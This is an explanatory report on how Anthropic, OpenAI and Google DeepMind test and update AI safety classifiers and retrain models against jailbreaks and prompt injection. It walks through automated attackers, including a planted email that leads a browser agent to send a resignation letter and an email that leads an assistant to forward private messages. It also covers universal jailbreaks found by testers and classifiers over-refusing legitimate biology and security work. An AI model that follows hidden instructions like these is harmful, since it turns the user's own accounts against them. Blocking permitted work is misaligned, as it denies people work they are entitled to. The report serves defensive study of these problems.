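Anthropic can retrain a classifier in under an hour, but it warned in 2025 that deploying the new version may take days. The company hasn't explained the delay in detail. Part of the reason is probably that a classifier reads every request, so a bad update can disrupt every user at once. The same model may also run in a chat app, a coding tool, an API and three other companies' clouds. For larger changes, people spend days attacking the new version to test it.

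Before release, engineers check that the classifier still covers the harmful topics, withstands known attacks, allows harmless requests and works the same way in every product. Most published figures on these checks come from Anthropic's own tests.

### Does it still block harmful requests?

Before a model launch in May 2025, Anthropic ran its candidate classifiers on several sets of biology questions. It counted a question as blocked if a classifier stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

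| Test set | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| 10,000 examples, made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful questions | 99.7% |
| Attacks that had worked in earlier bounty testing | 98.3% (previous system: 93.1%) |
| Questions from an internal trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
| WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to weapons | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a public test of laboratory virology | 72.3% |

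The 99.7% score mostly shows that the classifier learned what the engineers taught it, because all 10,000 examples come from the same 25 questions and Anthropic also trains its classifiers on known jailbreak techniques. The test is still useful for checking an update. If a retrained version scored 95%, the engineers would know that it had lost some of what the earlier version had learned.

The bounty attacks are a harder test because people wrote them to win money. Anthropic kept only those that had obtained at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The share that got through fell from 6.9% with the previous system to 1.7% with the new one. Anthropic had reason to worry about this result because its live classifiers were smaller than the ones it had tested most heavily and had to produce fewer false positives.

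Anthropic wasn't aiming to block 100% of the questions in the two public tests. The tests leave out the most dangerous questions to avoid helping attackers. A virologist might ask many of the remaining questions at work, so blocking them all would interfere with legitimate science. The scores are more useful for comparing versions. A sharp fall after an update would suggest that retraining had made the classifier miss questions it used to block, and a sharp rise would suggest that it had started to block general biology.

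### Does it withstand an attacker who adapts?

A fixed set of old attacks can't show how well a classifier stops someone who learns from each failure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a test of its cybersecurity safeguards against an automated attacker. The attacker is a language model without refusal training that can call the protected model up to 400 times. It finds out whenever the safeguards block it, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and software checks whether the attacker achieved it.

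Anthropic had removed two tasks from its test and added seven since its previous report, so it also ran the new version on three older models. Otherwise, a change in the score might have come from the tasks instead of the safeguards. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5, even though its classifiers let more requests through.

Anthropic also hired outside testers. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones.

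The results from a third firm, Trajectory Labs, were harder to interpret. Its testers spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic read the transcripts and concluded that one involved only finding and repairing a flaw, which its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers obtained material from Fable 5.1 through requests that were each acceptable under the policy. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, but only after a weaker model supplied the critical steps.

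Anthropic did not count any of these as a universal jailbreak, and it expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. That seems reasonable, though the company was again judging its own product. A classifier strict enough to stop these sessions would also block a good deal of ordinary defensive work.

### Does it leave harmless requests alone?

Public exam questions are a convenient test for false positives, but they don't resemble what most people ask. For its cybersecurity classifier, Anthropic instead sampled security-related sessions from two of its older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8. It used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, then measured how much of this work each set of safeguards would block. The older models' traffic is useful because people whom Fable had often blocked may have stopped asking it about security.

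Fable 5.1 blocked far less of this work than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

A classifier that blocked nothing would have no false positives, so Anthropic tested both requests that the classifier should allow and similar requests that it should block. The first set contained requests to find flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, which defenders usually have. The second contained requests to find flaws in compiled programs, a task more typical of attackers, who often have no access to the source. Fable 5.1 blocked less of the first set than Fable 5 did. Sonnet 5's safeguards failed to catch all of the second set.

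Fable 5.1's classifiers scored the maximum on a broader set of harmful cybersecurity requests. This is reassuring about that version, but the test can no longer detect improvements in the next one, though it can still detect a decline.

### Releasing it across products and clouds

The same classifier can perform differently in different products. In a coding tool, the model may read many files and work for hours, so the classifier processes very different text than in a short chat. Under its 2025 plan, Anthropic keeps testing whether its safeguards perform consistently across products. Its Responsible Scaling Officer must also review the safeguards before the company puts an existing model into a new kind of product or offers a new form of access, such as letting customers fine-tune it. Anthropic has a confidential internal document on how its safeguards work in partners' clouds.

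A release can reach some platforms before others. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in its own products and on its partners' clouds on the same day, but when Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, Anthropic restored it in its own products first and promised to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. The delay created no security gap because the model was still switched off on those clouds. A delay matters more when the model is already in service. Attackers may be able to keep using a new jailbreak on a cloud that hasn't received the update blocking it, and customers there have to wait longer for any reduction in false positives.

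The release can also go wrong if the output classifier stops running. The system can then either return an error or let answers through unchecked. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it would regard a period of unchecked harmful answers as worse than one in which a universal jailbreak was available, but it expected such failures to be rare.

Users may not notice a successful release, since the model's name stays the same. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test using harmless exam questions, warns that its results are a snapshot because Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time. Outsiders can repeat this kind of test after each update. It is harder for them to measure how many harmful requests a classifier misses, because they would have to attack the model.

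### Choosing the threshold

Developers test an updated classifier to estimate how many attacks it would catch and how many harmless requests it would block at each threshold. They then have to weigh these against each other to choose a threshold.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and ten of them are attacks. At one threshold, the classifier detects 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it stops an average of nine attacks a day and blocks about 1,000 harmless requests. At a stricter threshold, it detects 99% of attacks but has a false-positive rate of 0.2%, so it stops about one more attack a day and blocks about 1,000 more harmless requests.

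Even at the looser threshold, more than 99% of the requests the classifier blocks are harmless. This can happen even with a good classifier, because attacks are so rare that wrongly blocking a tiny fraction of harmless requests produces far more blocks than the attacks do.

The stricter threshold is worthwhile when 0.9*h* is greater than 1,000*c*, where *h* is the harm from one missed attack and *c* is the harm from one wrongly blocked request. A missed attack therefore has to be at least about 1,100 times as bad as a wrongly blocked request. It probably isn't that bad if it produces a crude phishing email, but it almost certainly is if it provides a missing step towards a biological weapon.

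Developers can't measure *h* or *c* by testing. Nobody has good statistics on how often an AI model's answer would lead to a weapon, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it can't quantify this risk from real-world data. The two kinds of error also affect different people: a false positive wastes some of a customer's time, while a successful attack may hurt people who have never used the model. A company that weighs only its customers' complaints will set the threshold too loosely. Engineers can calculate the trade-off, but deciding how much to inconvenience many people to protect others from a rare disaster is a value judgement.

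The simple calculation also leaves out several things that can change the answer:

- An attacker may need more than one answer. If the classifier judged each request independently, the chance of getting three harmful answers in three tries would be 1 in 1,000 at the looser threshold and 1 in a million at the stricter one. The real difference is smaller, because a jailbreak that works once will often work again.
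- The extra false positives may fall on a small group. If all 1,000 hit biologists who send 5,000 requests a day, one in five of their requests fails, while the overall rate still looks negligible.
- Fallback makes each false positive less costly.

Developers can also improve the classifier itself so that it catches more attacks at the same false-positive rate. This takes longer than changing a threshold. Anthropic's work on Fable 5's biology classifier shows what it involves.

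### How Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. By the time it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and its tests suggested that the model could help with real laboratory science. In one test, models of Fable 5's class outperformed specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Researchers need this skill to design gene therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

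Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, rather than delay the model for the weeks or months it estimated a more precise classifier would take. It admitted that its safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Across all subjects, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate would have been much higher for someone who used the model mainly for biology.

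The company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution. Staff described in detail the harmless uses that the classifier should allow, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology. Experts inside and outside Anthropic commented on the changes. Distinguishing dangerous work from beneficial work takes expertise because both can involve the same steps. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

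Engineers generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it allowed more harmless requests while still generally blocking harmful ones and dual-use research. Anthropic released it in early August, about two months after the launch. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

The new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than students, patients and doctors did. Blocked biology requests now go to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

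The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* accurately described the update as a loosening of the guardrails. Anthropic followed much the same steps as for blocking a new jailbreak, but in response to a complaint about false positives. Loosening a safeguard requires at least as much testing as tightening one, because a mistake can let harmful requests through, and the people who benefit from it won't report it.

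Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, or how that compares with the old one. The 85% figure therefore measures the benefit to users, but not any loss of safety. In August, Anthropic described the figure as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. A few weeks later, in September, it described it as the fall in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions would match only if nearly all the earlier fallbacks were on harmless requests of this kind.

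Anthropic reported a 60% drop in false positives for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, but this figure should also be read with caution because part of the drop came from a policy change that let the model look for flaws in source code. Such a change allows requests that the developer used to block on purpose, so the number of blocks falls even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

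### Blocked work and trusted access

pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the launch of Fable 5 drew an immediate backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and security. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56% when testers counted its refusals as wrong answers. The difference suggests that the safeguards stopped roughly four questions in ten.

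Falling back to another model reduced the loss to users but didn't remove it. On a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of those it handled itself, while the success rate was 17.6% for tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough guide to what users lost.

Security professionals also complain that the classifiers block much of their normal work by design. Anthropic concedes that many of the tasks it classes as high-risk, such as breaking into a client's system to test it, are routine for them. It says a legitimate test differs from a crime in who is doing the work and whether they have permission. A classifier can't establish either from the text of a request, because an attacker can also claim to have permission.

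techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November by a senior product engineer, describes two such blocks. In the first, the engineer asked Anthropic's coding tool to look for easy security improvements to his own product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. By Anthropic's published categories, repairing a known flaw is benign, so this was probably a false positive. He also wants to check whether published attack code would work against his own service. This falls much closer to exploit development, which Anthropic blocks deliberately. Better training data might prevent the first block, but the second would remain unless Anthropic changed its policy or knew who he was.

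Anthropic loosens safeguards for some customers after checking their identity and purpose, an approach called trusted access. Its Cyber Verification Program offers certain Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions for defensive security work. In September 2026, Anthropic said the programme would soon include its more capable Mythos models. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, while the restrictions in other fields stay in place.

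These programmes have come later than the safeguards they are meant to relax. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, it said that some biomedical researchers would get access in the coming weeks. On August 27, it announced that it had enrolled the first participants, with the US government as a partner. Other biologists and chemists still had to use Opus-class models. In early September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to add others in the US and abroad.

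The engineer also objected that applying meant waiting several business days, handing over a passport or other ID and giving up any exemption from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. These conditions are useful because an attacker who got into the programme would face weaker safeguards, and retained data would help Anthropic notice the misuse. But a large security firm can meet them more easily than one engineer who needs to fix a flaw the same day.

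He says he instead used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to confirm the flaw, help him fix it and verify the repair. He argues that criminals can do the same, so the safeguards mainly hinder defenders. That seems right in his case, because the block withheld only what an attacker could get elsewhere. It is a weaker argument for removing the safeguards altogether, since their main purpose is to withhold capabilities that Fable has and open models lack.

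## How is the underlying model updated against new attacks?

Updating a classifier doesn't change the model's behaviour. If an attack gets past the classifier, or contains nothing a classifier would recognise as harmful, the developer may need to train the model itself to resist. The usual method is adversarial training, in which engineers collect attacks that have fooled the model and train it on them.

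Developers can update the model against new attacks in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers pair each attack with a good response, and the model learns to imitate that response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training rewards those that resist the attack.

### Why retraining a model is slow and risky

The effects of retraining a model are harder to test than those of updating a classifier, because the model uses the same weights for everything it does. For example, training that makes it less likely to follow instructions in an email could also make it ignore instructions that its user wanted it to follow. A classifier has only one task, so engineers can see most of what has changed in a new version by testing it on harmful and harmless requests.

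The developer therefore has to test much more. Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran evaluations in seven areas, including cybersecurity, alignment and general ability. The unrestricted version, Mythos 5.1, resisted hidden instructions better than any earlier Claude model on an outside benchmark. But it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was a whole new model, so these results can't be traced to one change in training, but they show that a model can improve against one kind of attack while getting worse against another.

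Developers often try an easier fix before retraining the model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported weaknesses in how its new model handled some child safety topics. It largely dealt with them by editing the system prompt of its claude.ai app and left training changes for future models. Such an edit takes effect without new weights, and in tests of Mythos 5.1, the app's safety instructions improved the handling of harmful requests in short and long conversations. But a business that connects through the API doesn't get the app's system prompt, so it would have to write similar instructions itself.

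### Hidden instructions

Developers have published more about adversarial training against prompt injection, which classifiers handle badly, than against any other attack. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an AI agent reads, and the agent may follow them instead of its user's instructions.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, distinguishes an indirect prompt injection from a jailbreak by who supplies the malicious text. In a jailbreak, the user deliberately types it to get around the model's safeguards, whereas in an indirect prompt injection an outsider plants it and the user is the victim. The paper gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward the user's private messages to the attacker.

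The instruction itself may be harmless. People often ask an assistant to forward a message, and the request becomes an attack only because a stranger wrote it. Even a model that never produced dangerous or offensive text could follow a hidden instruction like this, and a classifier trained to recognise weapons or malware isn't designed to catch it. Closing the account wouldn't help either, because it belongs to the victim.

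Shi and colleagues trace the problem to the model, which doesn't reliably separate trusted instructions from data it should only read. External filters can catch some attacks but don't fix this weakness, which is the main argument for training the model despite the extra work.

### How OpenAI updated its Atlas browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model views pages, clicks and types for the user, often while logged in to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on December 22, describes how the company found a new class of attack on the agent and released an update:

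1. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacker learned by reinforcement learning, from its own successes and failures.
2. The attacker drafts a hidden instruction and sends it to a simulator. The simulator works out how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker uses the record to revise its draft. It repeats this several times before it commits to a final version.
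4. When the attacker discovers a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains an updated agent against it. Training gives priority to the attacks that the current agent fails to resist.
5. OpenAI also studies the records for weaknesses outside the model, such as in its monitoring or in the safety instructions it gives the agent.
6. It releases the updated agent and the stronger safeguards. The retrained agent described in December had already reached all Atlas users.

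OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to train its attacker partly because the attacks it worries about take many steps, and it is often unclear until the end whether they have succeeded. OpenAI reports that the trained attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

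In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing so, the agent reads the planted email, follows its instructions and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

The automated attacker can read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. This should help OpenAI find some attacks before criminals do. The attacker may still miss attacks that people would find, because it learns from different information and OpenAI chooses its goals. OpenAI says it can also feed techniques used by real attackers into the same process, which would cover some of what the automated search misses.

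### What OpenAI did not disclose about Atlas

OpenAI called the results an "early promise" but published no success rates for attacks on the old and new agents, so outsiders can't tell whether the new agent resists nearly all attacks of this class or only somewhat more than before. OpenAI also didn't say how long the update took from discovery to release.

OpenAI also doesn't discuss human review in its account. Someone presumably decides when a set of attacks is a new class and checks that the retrained agent still does ordinary work well, but OpenAI doesn't say who does this or who approves the release.

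The only human checks it describes are those made by the user. The agent is designed to ask for confirmation before some consequential actions, such as sending an email or buying something. OpenAI advises people to read these requests carefully, give the agent narrow instructions and keep it logged out of accounts it doesn't need. This advice makes sense because OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* notes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had issued a similar warning earlier that month. The centre advised organisations to concentrate on limiting the damage.

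On March 16, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that sophisticated attacks succeeded about half the time before setting off its countermeasures, according to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026). That figure could include attacks that a later safeguard stopped. OpenAI gave no earlier figure, so we can't tell from this one what the December update achieved. Lang also reports that OpenAI had begun to compare prompt injection to the tricks people use to deceive a company's employees. Companies usually train their staff to spot such tricks, but they also limit what any one employee can do after being fooled.

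### Google DeepMind's automated attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind has published much more evidence about a similar process. Google DeepMind (2025) says an internal team constantly attacks Gemini with automated tools, because looking for weaknesses manually is too slow to keep up with how quickly the models change. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections by hand but couldn't test enough of them that way.

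The tests use fictional conversations. In each one, the user has mentioned a private detail, such as a passport number, and then asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation that contains the attack. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses one of its tools to send the correct detail to the attacker, so software can score every attempt.

The attacker doesn't know the private detail or what the user said earlier. A good attack therefore has to work in many conversations, much as a universal jailbreak has to work on many requests. For each scenario, the researchers wrote 2,000 conversations, used some for the attack programs' practice runs, and measured success on others that weren't used for practice.

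The three main attack programs were TAP, Actor-Critic and Beam Search. The first two write attacks in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds strings of characters that mean nothing to a person. In every scenario, at least one program succeeded in over 70% of test conversations against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. Producing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

### Training Gemini 2.5

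The researchers used these programs to produce training data for Gemini 2.5. They started with varied fictional conversations and generated many thousands of attacks that worked on the model. They then needed examples of the right response, which was to carry out the user's request and ignore the attack.

To get responses for fine-tuning, the researchers added a warning to the prompt not to reveal private information. They kept the responses in which the attack failed, and a classifier removed any that still tried to follow the attack. Fine-tuning on these responses teaches the model to behave as though the warning were there. The model had written the responses itself, so they stayed close to its normal style, and training on them was less likely to make it worse at other things. The researchers combined this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

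Google trained Gemini on attacks that misused its email tool but kept the calendar tool for testing. It then used the attack programs to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5, with no other safeguards in place. The private detail in these tests was a passport number.

| Tool and attack program | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
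| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%, which Shi and colleagues summarise as a reduction of about 47% (in percentage points). Much of the improvement came from a lower success rate for Beam Search. For the two programs that write ordinary language, the average fell only from 91% to 62%, and TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool.

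The training didn't make TAP's attacks harder to find, either. Its best attack on Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries for each tool, compared with 2,700 and 4,320 on Gemini 2.0.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. The researchers think this probably made it more vulnerable. A model that is better at following instructions can also be better at following an attacker's, so some of the training's benefit may have only offset that.

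### Why old attacks are a poor test

Before running the new attacks, the team tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts involved five tools that the adversarial training had not covered.

On that evidence alone, the training seemed to have solved most of the problem and to work well even against attacks made with tools it hadn't used. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. An attacker who can practise on the new model doesn't have to rely on attacks that worked on the previous one.

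The researchers found a similar pattern when they tested each of the three attack programs against eight defences that developers can add around a model, such as a classifier that looks for signs of injection. In 16 of the 24 pairs, attacks developed against the defended model did at least as well as attacks developed without the defence. In the other eight, they did worse. The researchers suspect this was because the defence made it harder for the program to tell whether it was getting closer to a successful attack, even though the model was still vulnerable.

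### Side effects and other layers of defence

Earlier academic work often found that adversarial training makes models worse at ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to. After adversarial training, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1,392 on a public leaderboard for language models, level with other top models at its launch.

The score is good evidence against a large loss of general ability, but weaker evidence about small changes in how Gemini performs as an agent. For example, if Gemini had become slightly too suspicious of instructions in a shared document, a general leaderboard might not show it.

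The researchers also tested the training together with the warning. In the calendar test, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against the trained model alone and 6.2% of the time when the warning was added. The warning had already cut TAP's success to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 without the new training, so in this test the warning, a short instruction, helped far more than retraining the model.

Google can't simply add the warning everywhere, because users sometimes want an agent to share private information, such as giving an airline their passport number, and a rule against revealing it would interfere with those requests. A trained model could in principle learn to tell the airline from an attacker, which is one reason to keep working on the slower method.

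Google also uses other protections, such as a notice in Gemini that tells the user when the system has detected suspicious content in a file and removed the response (Google, 2025). Shi and colleagues regard adversarial training as one layer among several because nobody can list every possible attack in advance.

### Training GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks

Developers also use this kind of training against jailbreaks, though they publish fewer details. OpenAI's two latest generations of models illustrate the choice between changing the safeguards around a model and changing the model itself. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly strengthened the surrounding safeguards by adding probes that detect cyberattacks and improving coverage of universal jailbreaks that automated red-teaming had found. For GPT-6 Astra, it worked further on the model's own refusals.

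Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques, which it does not describe in detail.

The Gemini results raise the question of whether the attackers behind these figures could adapt to Astra. If the tests mostly reused jailbreaks developed against earlier models, the figures would probably overstate its resistance. OpenAI also cites a programme in which internal and external testers looked for jailbreaks and the company fixed what they found. That is better evidence that OpenAI is trying to keep up with new attacks, but the 91.5% figure doesn't measure how well the programme worked.

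OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make the model more cautious for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, without changing the weights for everyone else. This could avoid some later retraining. However, it depends on OpenAI flagging the right accounts, and a careful attacker will try to look like an ordinary customer.

### When safeguard changes arrive

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to publish a schedule for retraining their models or updating their safeguards, but their announcements show what prompted many of the changes.

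| Date | Change | Prompted by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Retrained Atlas agent and stronger surrounding safeguards | A new class of attack found by OpenAI's automated attacker |
| June 9, 2026 | Wide safety margins on Claude Fable 5 | Launch of a new model |
| July 1, 2026 | New cybersecurity classifier for Fable 5 | The Amazon jailbreak report and the government's order |
| August 2026 | Retrained biology classifier for Fable 5 | False positives |
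| September 1, 2026 | Updated cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 | Launch of a new model |
| September 2026 | Stronger refusals in GPT-6 Astra | Launch of a new model |

Both changes to Fable 5 between its launches involved classifiers. Poireault (2026) reported the first in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, on the day the model returned. Companies change the training of the model itself mainly when they release a new one, and OpenAI's Atlas agent is the clearest exception. OpenAI may have found Atlas easier to retrain because the agent serves one product, so the company could concentrate its tests on browsing. Fable 5, by contrast, has to work for every customer who writes code, analyses documents or asks about an illness.

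Leaving a fix to the next model can mean waiting months. Fable 5.1 came 12 weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 followed 10 weeks later, on November 9. If someone had found a weakness in Fable 5's refusals the day after its launch, and Anthropic had waited for Fable 5.1 to fix it, the weakness would have lasted almost three months. A classifier or a new system prompt might have covered it in the meantime.

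Release dates for new models also depend on much more than safety. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 came with cheaper processing of repeated material and new safeguards for businesses, and suggested that such packages could become standard for model releases. A safety improvement finished early may have to wait for the rest of the package, while a commercial deadline can leave less time for testing.

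A new model doesn't always bring new safeguards in every field. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5 and changed only those for cybersecurity. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic describes strong safeguards in both fields on Fable 5.2 and says it had recently expanded the programmes that give vetted organisations access to Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the system card's summary of how Anthropic trains its models.

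Because Fable and Mythos are still the same model, Anthropic has a reason to keep its strictest protections in classifiers, which it can relax for a vetted biologist or security firm. If it trained the model to refuse all advanced biology, it would need a second model for those customers.

Google's release dates are harder to interpret, because a new model card doesn't necessarily mean that Google has changed its defences. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 cards for Gemini models dated between February and early November 2026. The cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash are about three weeks apart, so Google has frequent opportunities to release a model with new adversarial training. But each date may mark an edit instead of a launch, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its safety policies and evaluation approach.

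Future AGI's *Breaking Gemini (Defender's View)* reports that Google added real-time screening for Gemini 4 Argon, whose model card is dated October 13. Future AGI is a software vendor, so its article is weaker evidence than an account from Google would be. If the article is right, this change also came with a new model, but it was made to the protections around the model and not necessarily to its training.

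## How quickly are jailbreaks fixed, and do the fixes hold?

Developers have published few repair times, and those few are measured from different starting points to different end points. None includes the weeks in which an attacker may already have been using the jailbreak. A quick repair also does little good if a slightly altered version of the attack works the next day.

### Published repair times

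Anthropic's 2025 plan estimated that adjusting a classifier would often take 1 to 10 days and fixing deeper flaws weeks to months. These figures are not a record of actual repairs, and Anthropic didn't say whether the time is counted from the report of a jailbreak or from the start of work on the fix. The company's safety policy at the time set no deadline in days, but it required Anthropic to find and fix jailbreaks promptly enough that they wouldn't meaningfully help an attacker cause a catastrophe.

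OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, within one business day of learning about them. CAISI, a US testing body, found that in some circumstances the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent. The full attack worked about half the time, and CAISI reported it to OpenAI immediately.

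That day covers only the time from report to repair, which is the part OpenAI controls, and not how long the flaws had already existed. They were also traditional software flaws, so this case doesn't show that OpenAI can retrain a classifier in a day.

Repair time is even harder to measure in other cases. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June 2026, but that period included negotiations with the US government. When a company never answers a jailbreak report, outsiders can't tell whether or when it fixed the jailbreak.

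A useful record would give four dates for each serious jailbreak: when it first appeared in the developer's logs, when the developer learned of it, when the fix reached every platform, and when testers last tried to get around the fix. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to publish such a record.

### OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI has published the fullest account of repeatedly attacking and fixing safeguards. In May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute began looking for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The two teams met as needed, about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to the findings.

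The institute had far more help than a criminal would have. OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on biological misuse. Testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, which helped them find weaknesses faster. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that testers could attack the others separately, and prevented its systems from banning their accounts.

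The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to make engineering changes to the product, others to correct how its systems enforced its policies, and others to train its classifiers further. OpenAI also tested its monitoring system against universal jailbreaks that the institute had found through manual and automated attacks. Several other flaws were configuration errors that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. If that content never reached the classifiers, retraining them would not have fixed these errors.

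The institute judged that the work substantially strengthened the full system. Towards the end, the institute's testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and they triggered many moderation flags while developing one. On the live service, those flags would probably have gotten an attacker banned before they finished.

This is good evidence that the repairs helped, because the same testers kept returning to attack the improved versions. But OpenAI didn't give success rates for the first and last rounds, or say how long it took to fix any of the reported problems. The argument about bans is also weaker against an attacker who spreads the work over many accounts.

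The institute's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was less conclusive. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't check whether the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

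OpenAI also reports that the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak from separate outside testing that OpenAI had verified. The test used known attacks, and Google DeepMind's experience with Gemini shows how much such a test can overstate a defence's strength.

For its next models, OpenAI relied more heavily on automated attackers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports over 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI promised to continue the search while the models are in service. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, applies a fix and tests again. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the models, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that this inconveniences some harmless users.

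### How repair time affects exposure

Repair time matters most for jailbreaks that anyone can look up. Suppose that new public jailbreaks appear at random, at an average rate *r*, and that each one works for a time *T* before the developer repairs the safeguard. At any given moment, an attacker can use a jailbreak if at least one has appeared within the preceding time *T*. On average, *rT* of them appear in a period of that length. If they appear independently of each other, the chance that none does is e^(−*rT*). The share of time in which at least one jailbreak works is therefore:

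1 − e^(−*rT*)

When *rT* is small, the share of time that a jailbreak is available is close to *rT*. With one new jailbreak a month and five days to fix each, that share is about 15%. If the developer needs only one day, it falls to about 3%. The developer could achieve the same reduction by strengthening its safeguards so that new jailbreaks appear one-fifth as often.

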